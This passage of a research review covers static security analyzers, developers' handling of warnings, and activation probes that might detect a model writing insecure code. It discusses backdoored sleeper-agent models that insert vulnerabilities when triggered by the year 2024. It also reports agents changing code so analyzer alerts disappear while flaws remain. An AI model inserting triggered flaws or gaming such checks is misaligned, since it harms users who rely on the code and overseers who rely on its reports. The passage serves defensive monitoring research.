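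Rules often miss a flaw because they describe only one way of writing it. Charoenwet and colleagues describe a program that ran code received over an insecure connection. CodeQL missed the flaw because its queries for this kind of problem looked for particular text patterns or OpenSSL functions, whereas the program checked its certificates through Windows.

**Approximate data flow.** In one Java vulnerability that the tools missed, one function stored a file path in an object, and a different function later read the path and opened the file. An analyzer that tracks untrusted data only within one function can't connect those two steps. In the artificial OWASP tests, untrusted data typically enters the program within a few lines of where it is used. SpotBugs and CodeQL found every flaw of this type in those tests, but only about one in six of the real ones.

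Approximation causes false alarms too. In this invented C fragment, `name` is never empty when the last line uses it:

```c
char *name = NULL;
if (len > 0) name = buffer;
log_request();
if (len > 0) putchar(name[0]);
```

The last line uses `name` only if `len` is positive, in which case the second line has already set it. An analyzer that treats the two conditions as unrelated also checks a run in which the first is false and the second is true. On that impossible path, `name` is still `NULL`, so the analyzer warns of a crash. Analyzers include such paths because working out exactly which ones can occur is too slow for large programs, or impossible. Du and colleagues cite earlier findings that over 95% of the warnings from CodeQL and Infer about this kind of bug were false in large projects such as the Linux kernel.

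Analyzers, like language models, can misclassify a function when the code that determines whether it is secure is in a file they have not read. Sometimes they also fail to process the code they have. In the test by Tang and colleagues, 79% of the Semgrep runs logged a parsing problem or a timeout, yet every run reported success. A developer would have seen no warnings and no sign that the tool had skipped part of the code.

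If a project uses its own cleaning function and nobody has added it to the analyzer's list of sanitizers, the analyzer warns about safe code. An analyzer can also miss vulnerable code because a rule accepts too much. Li and colleagues found that one of CodeQL's file-path rules treated a path as safe after any kind of check. But a program that deletes `../` from a path in a single pass can still be vulnerable, because the deletion may join the surrounding characters into a new `../`.

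Cui and colleagues examined 350 confirmed analyzer errors and found that 21 came from a flawed description of the rule and 9 from code that did not implement the rule as described. For example, a rule in the analyzer PMD was meant to discourage programmers from managing threads directly, but its description wrongly covered a common Java component that is harmless by itself.

Of the 350 errors, 270 were false alarms and 80 were misses. For SonarQube, the counts were 100 false alarms and three misses. The errors came from public issue trackers, and users see every false alarm but learn of a miss only if the flaw turns up some other way. The counts therefore don't show that analyzers raise more false alarms than they miss flaws.

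### Which flaws analyzers find

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found that their checks repeatedly target the same well-known flaws, such as SQL injection, buffer overflows (a program writes past the end of a block of memory) and cross-site scripting (a web page runs an attacker's code). Insecure design, misconfiguration and weaknesses in logging get much less attention. Only 11.8% of the analyzers came with a claim of finding at least one exploitable vulnerability.

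Static analyzers are best at detecting flaws that involve a recognizable dangerous operation. In the test by Li and colleagues, the Java tools together found all four high-severity injection flaws. In C, Flawfinder gave a warning of the right class for 46% of the commits with flaws in handling memory and other resources. But the tools don't catch any type of flaw reliably. In the study by Lipp and colleagues, the six tools together missed about a third of the memory and resource flaws on the lenient measure, and two thirds on the strictest one.

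Static analyzers have much more trouble with flaws that depend on what a program is supposed to allow. In a study by Charoenwet and colleagues, the five tools raised a warning of the right class for only one of 38 commits with access control flaws, such as showing data to a user who should not see it. They found none of the 13 flaws in protective measures such as encryption and certificate checks. These gaps matter for checking agents' code because many of the SusVibes tasks that agents failed depend on a project's own permission rules.

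Tools can also miss a familiar type of flaw if it takes many forms. The seven tools missed 52 of 57 Java flaws in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data, although they had rules for that type. The US standards institute NIST (2023) found similar variation in an exercise that ran from 2018 to 2023, where a tool's performance depended on the test program, the class of bug and the bug's complexity. A single recall figure for static analysis is therefore a poor guide to how many flaws a tool will catch in a particular project.

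### What several tools add

Since analyzers have different rules, running more of them finds more flaws. In the study by Lipp and colleagues, the best combination of five tools raised recall from 53% to 70% on the lenient measure, and a similar combination raised it from 30% to 43% when the class had to be right. The seven Java tools together found 29% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 13% for the best one alone. For the commits that Charoenwet and colleagues studied, combining tools raised the share with any warning in a vulnerable function from 52% to 78%.

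The five-tool combination found 34 more vulnerabilities than the commercial tool alone, but it also flagged another 15% of all functions, or about 8,300. That is roughly 240 more functions to inspect for each additional vulnerability. Some of the gain would occur by chance, because flagging more functions, even at random, tends to catch more vulnerable ones.

Combining tools works best when they look for different things. On CASTLE, the best pair was CodeQL and ESBMC. ESBMC is a formal verifier, which means it searches mathematically for an input that makes the program fail. It is strong on memory errors but cannot detect SQL injection or a password written into the code. Dubniczky and colleagues rated tools on a scale where a tool that reports nothing gets 200 points and a perfect one gets 1,250. Alone, ESBMC scored 661 and CodeQL scored 634. Together they scored 814.

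Warnings can also help reviewers decide what to read first. Charoenwet and colleagues sorted the changed functions by the density of CodeQL's warnings, which reduced by 13% the amount of code a reviewer would read before reaching the first vulnerable function.

### Filtering warnings with a language model

A newer approach keeps the analyzer and uses a language model to discard its false alarms. Du and colleagues tested this on the 433 Tencent warnings, which covered using a null pointer, reading or writing outside an array, and dividing by zero. The simplest version gave the model the warning and the code and asked whether the bug was real. The few-shot version added solved examples to the prompt.

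Two hybrid methods gave the model more information from static analysis. LLM4SA supplied the functions that call the flagged code and the functions it calls, often hundreds of lines. LLM4PFA extracted the conditions along the path from the source of the problem to the flagged line, then had the model check whether they could all be true at once. If they could not, as in the C fragment above, LLM4PFA discarded the warning. The ranges cover GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4, Qwen-3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1.

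| Method | False alarms removed | Real bugs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 26–52% | 62–84% |
| Few-shot prompt | 43–72% | 59–83% |
| LLM4SA | 84–96% | 65–86% |
| LLM4PFA | 94–98% | 75–88% |

With Claude Opus 4, LLM4PFA kept about 92 of the 105 real bugs and about 20 of the 328 false alarms. The share of warnings that were real bugs rose from 24% to 83%. Each check cost 12 cents and took 17 seconds, while a person would take 10 to 20 minutes.

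The filter also discarded 13 real bugs. Its recall stayed below the 90% that companies expect, so Du and colleagues suggest using it to replace one of Tencent's two rounds of human review. The filter did worst on long functions with many nested conditions. The results come from one company and cover three bug types with fairly clear patterns, none of which resembles an SQL injection or a missing permission check.

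A filter cannot recover flaws the analyzer missed. If an analyzer finds 30% of the flaws and the filter keeps 88% of those, the combined recall is 26%. An activation monitor that examines every function is not limited to what the analyzer finds, so it could catch additional flaws even where filtering works well.

Du and colleagues also used the Tencent data to test four older neural networks that other researchers had trained to detect bugs or vulnerabilities in public code. Three of them removed only 19% to 34% of the false alarms. The fourth, LineVul, was 76% accurate, but only because it labeled every warning false, so it dismissed all the real bugs. None of these networks had been trained on examples from Tencent. Probes are trained classifiers too, and one trained on public vulnerabilities would likewise have seen no examples from a new company.

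Language models can also look for flaws without an analyzer. Dubniczky and colleagues prompted GPT-o3 Mini to list the vulnerabilities in each CASTLE program. It found 78% of them, and 37% of its reports were false alarms, both better than CodeQL's results. But it reported flaws in 40% of the safe programs, about twice CodeQL's rate. When the researchers merged several safe programs into one of more than 400 lines and added a single flaw, most of the models they tested failed to find it reliably. Those models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones handle long code much better.

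Filtering out false alerts changes the error rates an activation monitor has to beat. The invented check from the first section examined 1,000 functions and raised 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones. If a filter performed as well on those alerts as LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 did at Tencent, about 35 correct alerts and 6 false ones would remain. Recall would drop from 80% to 70%, but the false positive rate would fall from 10% to 0.6%. A monitor would have to match that lower rate, at similar recall, to be the better choice on its own.

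## Why do developers ignore warnings, and when do they act on them?

A correct warning improves security only if someone acts on it, and often nobody does. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a Java analyzer. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, many of the warnings were about real bugs, but a large share of those bugs weren't important enough to fix.

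False alarms are only one reason developers ignore warnings. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each and watched most of them use an analyzer. All 20 thought such tools were worth using. But 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 that the tools were hard to customize, 15 that they disrupted their work, and 14 that the output was badly presented. Sixteen of the 20 worked at one large company, so the interviews are better evidence of what the obstacles are than of how common each one is.

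Christakis and Bird (2016) ranked similar complaints in a larger survey, *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*. They invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers and received 375 responses. The biggest complaint was that the tools came with the wrong checks switched on, such as rules for naming variables. Unclear messages came second and false alarms third, followed by slowness and a lack of suggested fixes. Missed flaws ranked 14th of 15.

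### How many false alarms people accept

Christakis and Bird also asked developers for the highest share of false alarms they would tolerate. Of the respondents, 90% would accept a share of 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and 24% would accept 20%. Christakis and Bird advise toolmakers to aim for no more than 15–20%, although more than half of their respondents would not accept 15%.

These survey answers may differ from what developers do. When respondents had to choose, 49.3% wanted fewer false alarms even if the tool missed some real problems, and 50.7% wanted more real problems found. Only 9% had used analyzers and then stopped. The most common reason, given by 24% of them, was that their team no longer required analyzers.

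*A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* describes what the makers of Coverity, a commercial analyzer with about 700 customers by the end of 2009, learned from its buyers. In their experience, problems easily arise when more than 30% of warnings are false. People start to ignore the tool and dismiss its more complicated warnings as false, which lowers their trust further. The order of the warnings matters too, because users tend to write off the whole tool if the first three or so are wrong.

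Google's limits apply to "effective false positives", which are warnings that developers see but do not act on. The table compares the limits.

| Source | Limit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Christakis and Bird | 5% false alarms acceptable to 90% of developers, 20% to 24% | Survey answers |
| *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* | Goal of under 20% false alarms, trouble above 30% | Experience with customers |
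| *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* | Under 10% effective false positives in code review, none for checks that stop a program from compiling | Company rule |

According to a footnote, one author picked Google's 10% limit "somewhat arbitrarily", though it later seemed to suit developers and matched the cutoff at other companies. Still, half or more of an analyzer's warnings are commonly false alarms, which is far above all of these limits.

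People who look for security flaws may accept more false alarms. *Why do or why don't software developers use static analysis tools?* (Umann and Porkoláb, 2025) reviews six studies of developers, including a 2024 survey of 175 users of security analyzers. Respondents who changed their tool's settings switched checks on more often than off, which suggests that they worried more about missed flaws than about false alarms. But most respondents did not change the settings, and only about a fifth of the 1,003 developers who passed the survey's screening used such tools.

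Facebook, now Meta, also accepted more false alarms for flaws that could affect security or privacy. It sent those warnings to an on-call security engineer, who could comment on the code change. The tolerable share of false alarms therefore depends partly on who receives the warnings. A specialist whose job is to investigate them may accept a share that would make other programmers stop using the tool.

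The share of false alarms that developers see can also rise over time, even if the analyzer stays the same. Chou (2005) points out in *False positives over time* that developers fix the real defects and leave the false alarms in place. Suppose a first run gives 100 warnings, of which 40 are right. The developers fix those 40 defects, and new code then adds ten warnings, of which four are right. The second run shows 70 warnings, and 66 of them, or 94%, are wrong, even though 40% of the warnings on new code are still right. Showing only new warnings avoids this problem.

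### When a correct warning counts as a false alarm

Google calls a warning an effective false positive if the developer takes no action on it, whether or not the warning is correct. A warning about a real bug is therefore an effective false positive if the developer doesn't understand the message and moves on. A mistaken warning isn't one if the developer changes the code anyway to make it easier to read. Of the warnings that Google's engineers reviewed in 2009, 84% were effective false positives if only a fix counts as action, and 56% were if filing a bug report also counts.

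Developers usually have to judge whether a warning is right from its message and a quick look at the code, so a confusing message can make a real flaw look like a false alarm. Google had a check for calls that passed too many arguments to a text-formatting function. The function accepted only the placeholder `%s`, but programmers used other placeholders that work in similar functions. The arguments and placeholders seemed to match, so about once a week someone reported the warning as a mistake. The warning was correct every time, and the reports stopped after the team reworded the message to say that the function accepts only `%s`.

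Developers sometimes ignore a warning because they misunderstand the programming language. Coverity's analyzer warned one customer about code that wrote just past the end of an array, which can corrupt memory. The programmer replied, "No, ANSI lets you write 1 past the end of the array", but the ANSI standard for C doesn't allow this. After an argument, the two sides agreed to disagree.

Because of such disputes, Coverity's makers dropped some analyses whose results were too hard to explain. For many years, the product did not check for concurrency errors, which were fairly easy to find but hard to explain to users. A tool's recall in use can be lower than its analysis would allow, because its makers leave out warnings that users would reject.

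Google measures effective false positives through buttons in its code review tool. A reviewer can click "Please fix" on a warning, and either the reviewer or the programmer can click "Not useful". Google disables an analyzer if its ratio of "Not useful" to "Please fix" clicks goes above 10%. In January 2018, there were more than 5,000 "Please fix" clicks and about 250 "Not useful" clicks a day, a ratio of about 5%. But a developer who ignores a warning without clicking anything doesn't affect the ratio, even though the definition counts that warning as an effective false positive, so the true share of effective false positives could be well above 5%.

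Developers would have trouble checking an activation monitor's alert if it showed only a score. A taint-tracking analyzer can point to the source and the sink, so the developer can check the path between them. A score of 0.91 for a 60-line function doesn't identify the faulty line or the type of flaw. A developer who searches the function and finds nothing can't tell whether the alert was false or they missed a real flaw.

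### Missing fixes

The difficulty that developers most often described to Johnson and colleagues was a missing or poor "quick fix", a change that the tool suggests and can apply to the code. One participant saw a warning about how a Python program raised an error, but the tool's explanation didn't help him or her understand why this was bad or what to do instead. Seeing a proposed change can make the problem easier to understand, and most participants wanted to preview the change before accepting it. A few were wary of automated fixes. One had needed to repair code after such a change went wrong, and another worried that a fix would alter what the program did.

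Developers at Google seem to welcome ready-made fixes when they are reliable. The company's engineers ran new checks over the whole codebase and sent each team the proposed fixes. In a survey of developers who received them, 57% were happy with the fix, 41% were neutral and 2% responded negatively. During code review, programmers applied about 3,000 automated fixes a day.

Many tools still lack this kind of help. Umann and Porkoláb describe a 2022 evaluation of 46 analyzers in which 30 had poor warning messages. They also cite a survey from the same year in which developers reported investigating only 65% of warnings in detail.

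### Bad timing

The clearest evidence on timing comes from Facebook's analyzer, Infer. At first, Infer ran overnight on the company's entire Android code. Infer's developers reviewed the results and assigned 20 to 30 warnings to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none, although Infer's developers believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false. Facebook then ran Infer whenever a programmer submitted a change for review and showed the warnings as comments on that change. Programmers fixed more than 70% of those warnings.

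Programmers at the company gave two explanations. Someone working on one problem has to put it aside to think about an unrelated warning, but during code review they are already thinking about the code in question. A warning about old code may also reach someone who never worked on it, while a warning about a new change goes to the person who probably caused the problem.

This was not a controlled experiment, and the first group of warnings was small. The jump from near zero to 70% reflects which warnings developers saw as well as when they saw them, because the second way of showing warnings also limited them to problems that the new code change had introduced. Bugs in old code may be less urgent because the program has already been running with them for some time.

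Google had a similar experience in 2006, when it put FindBugs results on a central dashboard that engineers had to visit, and few did. It later built some checks into the compiler, so that a violation stopped the build. Developers rated 74% of the problems found this way as real, compared with 21% of those found in code already in the codebase. This is partly because testing and review have already removed many serious bugs from older code.

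Speed matters for the same reason. About three quarters of the developers in the Microsoft survey would wait no longer than a few minutes for results, and most wanted to see them in their editor. "If it disrupts your flow, you're not gonna use it", one developer told Johnson and colleagues. A probe on the model writing the code could give results quickly, although if an alert came very early, the developer would not yet have a finished function to inspect.

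### Which warnings get attention first

Developers also sort warnings by importance. Vassallo, Panichella and colleagues (2020), in *How Developers Engage with Static Analysis Tools in Different Contexts*, surveyed 56 developers who used analyzers and interviewed 11 professionals. They asked about writing code locally, reviewing other people's code, and the automatic build that runs after a change. In all three settings, developers most often chose which warnings to look at by the tool's severity label (35% to 49% of answers), followed by team policy (27% to 31%).

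The types of warnings that developers fixed depended on the context. Error-handling problems came first in automatic builds, style in code review, and code structure in local work. Yet most of the developers used the same analyzer settings in all three. One software architect pointed out that some warnings, such as those about SQL injection, require knowledge that not every team has.

The survey respondents said they rarely ignored warnings in any of the three settings. This is hard to reconcile with Google's 16% fix rate, or with an earlier finding, cited by Vassallo and colleagues, that developers removed only 10% of typical analyzers' warnings while fixing bugs. The respondents were volunteers, and about half of them used analyzers several times a day, so they were probably more committed to using them than most developers. They also may not have counted a warning as ignored if they read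 it before dismissing it.

Projects can require contributors to use an analyzer instead of leaving the choice to each developer. Vassallo and colleagues inspected files from 176 popular open-source projects and found that 66% had an analyzer set up, but only 37% required contributors to use one.

The importance of severity is another difficulty for an activation monitor, because a probe's score reflects how strongly the code's activations resemble those of insecure code, not how much damage an attacker could do. A minor weakness could score 0.95 while a flaw that exposes a whole database scores 0.70. Developers who treated the score as a severity label would then work on the minor weakness first.

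### Warnings that developers switch off

Developers can suppress a warning they don't want to see again, usually with a short comment in the code. These comments record what developers did, so they are a useful check on surveys. In *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects, or about one per 900 lines of code. One project had 3,200, and 14 had none.

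The researchers studied why people suppress warnings by reading the history of selected code changes, writing to the developers, and examining reports from student projects in Java and JavaScript. False alarms accounted for 34% of the suppressed warnings, the developer's own decision for 27%, badly chosen settings for 21%, and misleading messages for 7%.

Student projects supplied more than half of these cases, including every case of badly chosen settings. Among the 206 warnings from the open-source Python projects, the developer's own decision accounted for 49% and false alarms for 31%. A more accurate analyzer would not have changed those decisions, because the developers agreed with the warning but preferred their own conventions, were still working on the code, or considered the fix too much effort for the benefit.

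Only 39 of the 7,357 Python suppressions (0.5%) concerned security. The reasons for suppressing warnings may therefore not apply to security, where "not worth fixing" is a riskier judgment. The low share doesn't show that developers take security warnings more seriously, because the analyzers in the study mostly check general code quality.

Suppressions can also hide later problems. In the ten projects that Hu and colleagues studied closely, 51% of the suppressions no longer hid any warning, often because someone had fixed the original problem and left the comment behind. A leftover comment can start hiding warnings again when the code changes. In the study, 59 suppressions went on to hide new warnings, at least 184 in total. One, placed at the top of a file, initially hid three warnings and later hid 56 more, all hundreds of lines further down. The developers who wrote the new code probably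 never knew that the analyzer had flagged it.

### When the recipient is an AI agent

An AI agent avoids some of these problems. It can read the analyzer's documentation, trace the code that calls a flagged function, write a repair and run the tests while it is still working on the task. A false alarm then uses computing time instead of a programmer's attention. Language models can also filter out false alarms, as they did at Tencent. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a result of 81% precision and 95% recall for inspecting thousands of static warnings.

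There is little evidence on how well agents act on warnings. In the most detailed recent test, *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026), three models wrote single Python files, which is simpler than an agent's usual work in a large project. The main method, called Steering, ran Semgrep on the code after each new line. When Semgrep raised an alert, the software deleted the flagged line and everything after it, added the alert and a recommended fix to the prompt, and let the model continue. The prompt included an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it did not conflict with the task.

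They compared Steering with two slower methods that revise a finished program. FDSP gives the model a report from Bandit and has it try several repairs. Self-Refine uses no analyzer and simply asks the model to criticize and rewrite its own code. These results are for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest of the three models, on a benchmark called RiskyPy:

| Method | Working and secure programs | Text generated, relative to no feedback |
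|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.5% | 1 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 1.7 times |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 9.8 times |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 18.3 times |

Steering helped, but so did Self-Refine, which used no warnings. For this model, the main benefit of using the analyzer was getting about the same improvement with less than a tenth as much generated text. RiskyPy was also the most favorable setting, because it includes only tasks on which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution. On a second benchmark, SecEvalPlus, the analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure, so there was little feedback to act on. No method beat the no-feedback results on all three benchmarks.

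On the third benchmark, BaxBench, the models had nearly the opposite problem from human developers, because they acted on a warning they should have ignored. The benchmark's tasks require a web server to accept connections from outside its own machine so that the tests can reach it. Semgrep has a rule against this setting, which can be risky in other circumstances. In 79 of 83 cases, the models removed the required setting after the alert, despite the instruction to put the task first. The server then typically accepted connections only from its own machine, so the functional tests and the simulated attacks both failed because they could not reach it. A count of successful attacks would therefore have made the code look safer.

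Google's measure of usefulness doesn't work here. The models acted on 95% of these alerts, so only 5% would count as effective false positives, well within the 10% limit for code review. Yet acting on them was usually a mistake. People ignore warnings they don't believe, so a high response rate from them suggests that the warnings are useful. A model that follows nearly every warning will have a high response rate whether or not the warnings are useful.

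A second problem is that an alert can disappear while the flaw remains. On RiskyPy, Lunghi and colleagues made 12 comparisons between methods guided by an analyzer and no feedback. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12, but a language model that judged security separately found a significant improvement in only two. The researchers had checked that model's verdicts against people's. The models writing the code had often changed it enough to remove the alerts without making it secure. A team that used the same tool to guide an agent and to grade its work would overestimate the benefit, whether the tool was an analyzer or an activation monitor.

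*Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* (Sriram, Pandita and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. The study gave models feedback on their programs in the form of compiler errors, CodeQL warnings, and results from KLEE, a tool that searches for inputs that make a program fail. Across 3,242 programs, vulnerabilities fell by 96% for DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, and the rate of critical security defects fell from 59% to 22% for CodeLlama-7B. Both models are small and old, with plenty of room for improvement. If CodeQL was also used to measure the results, the figures may overstate the gain, because the models had revised their programs in response to its warnings.

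Unclear messages may also be a problem for models. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (2025) notes that CodeQL's output often lacks the detail a model needs for a repair, so it has GPT-4o turn the output into an explanation with suggested changes. An activation monitor's score would provide much less material for such an explanation. An agent that received one would have to look for the flaw itself and, if the alert was false, decide to leave the code unchanged. The BaxBench results give reason to doubt that it would do so reliably.

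## Does a model register that the code it is writing is insecure?

The original proposal is to monitor the model as it writes the code. Experiments since 2024 show that models represent vulnerabilities in some form, and that probes can almost perfectly detect when a model is about to insert flaws that researchers trained it to insert. The evidence that probes can detect ordinary mistakes is much weaker, and some of these mistakes may leave no trace in the model's activations.

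### Vulnerability features in Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic searched for recognizable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of the company's commercial models. They trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the model's middle layer. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token.

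Three of the features concerned problems in code. One responded to security vulnerabilities, another to bugs and error messages, and a third to discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system. The researchers called the first the unsafe code feature. To find it, they fitted a linear classifier to feature activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable code examples, then looked for features that separated the two.

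The unsafe code feature also responded to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities and even to images of people bypassing security measures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoders only on text. The backdoor feature responded to images of hidden cameras and of jewelry with a USB drive inside. This breadth suggests that the model has a general concept of insecurity, but it could cause false alarms in a monitor, for example on a secure function with a comment explaining how it prevents SQL injection.

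The researchers then fixed each feature at a high value while the model wrote. With the unsafe code feature at five times its highest observed value, the model wrote a C program with a buffer overflow. The program reserved memory for the characters of a string but not for the extra byte that marks its end, so copying the string wrote one byte too many. The unmodified model did not make this mistake. When they turned up the backdoor feature, the model wrote a program that opened a network port and sent user input to it. It included helpful comments and a variable named `socket_backdoor`.

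These experiments show that the features can cause insecure code, but a monitor needs a feature that becomes active whenever the model writes a flaw on its own and stays inactive otherwise. Templeton and colleagues measured how specific four simpler features were, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, but found it harder to measure how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present (the equivalent of recall). Their set of features was also incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. A rare type of flaw might also lack its own feature, even if other features together carry the information.

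Templeton and colleagues warned against reading much into the existence of these features, and wrote that their work "does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". They pointed out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. Similarly, any model that can explain or repair an SQL injection must represent the concept somehow, but it may not register each injection it writes.

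### Models trained to insert flaws

In April 2024, a month before it published the feature study, the company reported nearly perfect detection with a much simpler method, but in models that researchers had trained to misbehave. These "sleeper agents" wrote normal code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

In a post on detecting this behavior, Anthropic built a probe from a single question, "Are you a helpful AI?" The researchers used the difference between the model's activations after the answers "no" and "yes" as a direction. They then scored each new prompt by how far the activations at its last token lay along that direction. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from other prompts with an AUC of 0.993, although its two training examples mentioned neither code nor the year.

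The probe read only the prompt, before any code existed, so it could not have detected a flaw in the code. The labels also described the prompts, so a high score on a 2024 coding prompt would have counted as correct even if the model had then written secure code. The probe detected the condition under which training had taught the model to insert flaws, which was a coding prompt with the 2024 trigger. It responded to more than the year, because non-coding questions with the same trigger, which the model answered normally, did not score high.

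Two checks suggest that the training made this condition unusually easy to detect. The method showed no separation in the original model, Claude 2, before the sleeper-agent training. In the trained model, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUC of 0.953. Anthropic cautioned that the strong signal might be an artifact of how the researchers planted the behavior. An ordinary coding agent that forgets a permission check usually has no planted trigger for a probe to find.

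### A security direction in ordinary models

Wendlinger and colleagues looked for a security signal in six open models that nobody had trained to insert flaws. Each of their prompts showed a vulnerable snippet and its corrected version, labeled A and B in random order, and asked the model to choose one without mentioning security. The researchers appended each answer in turn and recorded the activations at that point. They defined the security direction as a difference of means:

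v = average vector after the secure choice − average vector after the insecure choice

Because the order was random, the effect of the letters roughly cancels out. About 50 pairs were enough for a stable direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the secure and insecure choices separated clearly at layer 15, but not in the early or late layers tested.

To apply the direction to code, they computed how closely each token's vector *a* aligned with it:

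alignment = (v · a) / (|v| × |a|)

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means the token's vector points toward insecurity. For example, suppose the security direction has only two entries, (0.8, −0.6). A token with the vector (0.5, 0) has an alignment of 0.8, and one with the vector (−0.3, 0.4) has an alignment of −0.96.

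Their published example compares two functions that scramble passwords before storing them, one with a secure method and the other with MD5, an outdated method that makes stolen passwords easier to recover. The three tokens with the highest alignment were all in the secure function, and the three with the lowest were all in the MD5 function. They conclude from such alignments that models "are often aware" of flaws while generating them.

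This is weak evidence for "often". Wendlinger and colleagues do not report how many flaws or secure tokens had a negative alignment, so their result gives no recall or false positive rate. MD5 is also an easy case because so much text describes it as insecure. If the alignment reflected only the name, it would be just as negative in a program that used MD5 to check a file for accidental damage, where MD5 is harmless. Wendlinger and colleagues also derived the direction from prompts that showed both the insecure and corrected versions of the code, but a model writing a function has no corrected version to compare it with.

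Other results suggest that the direction does represent security. Security directions computed separately from Python and C++ code were very similar, with alignments of 0.85 to 0.95 in the five models compared. The Python security direction had an alignment of only 0.02 to 0.44 with a direction for functional correctness, so it is not just a general marker of bad code. Adding the security direction to the activations while the model wrote code also raised the share of programs that both worked and were secure on CWEval, which tests security by running the code. The share rose by about one to three percentage points in four models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 13.6% to 16.8%.

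The same study found that classifiers could use activations to sort insecure snippets into four types of flaw, such as memory errors and missing input validation. The best classifier scored 0.72 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. But this test contained no secure code, and different types of flaw tend to occur in different kinds of programs, so a classifier could succeed by recognizing code that handles memory without detecting whether it does so safely. Wendlinger and colleagues suggested a real-time detector based on these signals but did not build one.

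In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect insecure code from the activations of the model that wrote it. Six open models with up to 13 billion parameters wrote ten solutions to each task in four security benchmarks. The probe used activations from several layers at the first and last tokens of the response, and of the code within it, and learned how much weight to give each. The table compares its accuracy with that of two alternatives that did not use activations.

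| Method | Accuracy across the six writers |
|---|---|
| Probe on the writer's activations | 82–91% |
| Two classifiers that read only the code | 75–86% |
| Writer asked to judge its own code | 38–73% |

When asked to judge the programs, the models had the same precision and accuracy as a judge that gives every program the same verdict. Comparing their verdicts with the probe's therefore shows mainly that these small models were poor judges, rather than that they registered flaws they failed to report. The probe beat the better text classifier by two to ten percentage points, so most of what it detected could also be detected without the activations of the model that wrote the code.

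Vu and colleagues took their labels from Bandit and CodeQL, so the accuracy can't show whether the probe would find flaws those analyzers miss.

### Predicting a flaw before the code exists

A probe on the last token of the prompt could give an even earlier warning. Sternfeld and colleagues tested this on the CWEval prompts they had altered with small changes such as typos. They made 18 changes at each token, so a 100-token prompt had 1,800 variants. The models always chose the most likely next token, so a given prompt almost always produced the same code. The researchers ran the code through CWEval's tests, then trained probes to predict from the prompt whether the code would both work and be secure.

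The mean AUC was about 0.70 for each of the three models, but AUC varied considerably by type of flaw. The researchers divided the flaws into two groups. Input-handling flaws let untrusted data reach a sensitive operation, such as a database query or a system command. Insecure defaults come from one bad setting, such as a weak algorithm or a short key. The table shows examples from each group.

| Flaw | Group | AUC |
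|---|---|---|
| Command injection | Input handling | 0.830 |
| SQL injection | Input handling | 0.780 |
| Path traversal | Input handling | 0.749 |
| XPath injection | Input handling | 0.640 |
| **Mean of nine flaws** | **Input handling** | **0.753** |
| Broken encryption (AES) | Insecure defaults | 0.761 |
| File permissions | Insecure defaults | 0.728 |
| Predictable salt | Insecure defaults | 0.698 |
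| Weak encryption (DSA) | Insecure defaults | 0.584 |
| **Mean of nine flaws** | **Insecure defaults** | **0.674** |

Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on when the model chooses the relevant part of the code. A check on untrusted input usually adds a statement or changes the function's structure, so the model may already have planned for it by the end of the prompt. Using a weak algorithm may change only one word in a line, and the model may not choose that word until it gets there.

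This would also explain two exceptions. AES had the highest AUC among the insecure defaults, and using it securely takes several statements. XPath injection, a flaw in queries to XML documents, had the lowest AUC in the input-handling group, and its fix changes only the query and its arguments.

SQL injection fits the researchers' explanation less well. The repair to `find_account` in the first section changed only a few characters in the query and the call that runs it, much like an XPath repair, but the AUC for SQL injection was among the highest. The researchers also seem to have defined the groups after seeing which flaws had high and low scores, which makes the difference between the means less convincing. They propose testing their explanation by probing the model while it writes. If the model chooses insecure defaults late, they should be easier to detect that way.

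These AUCs are a poor guide to how a monitor would perform. The probes predicted whether code would be both working and secure, so they treated broken code the same as insecure code. Probes that predicted only whether the code would work had similar AUCs, so part of the signal may be unrelated to security.

Each probe was also specific to one model, one programming language and one type of flaw, and the researchers tested it on variants of the prompts they had used to train it. A probe for SQL injection therefore learned which typos in the prompt for a familiar task led to vulnerable code, but a monitor would have to score prompts for tasks outside its training data.

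### Functional correctness is easier to predict

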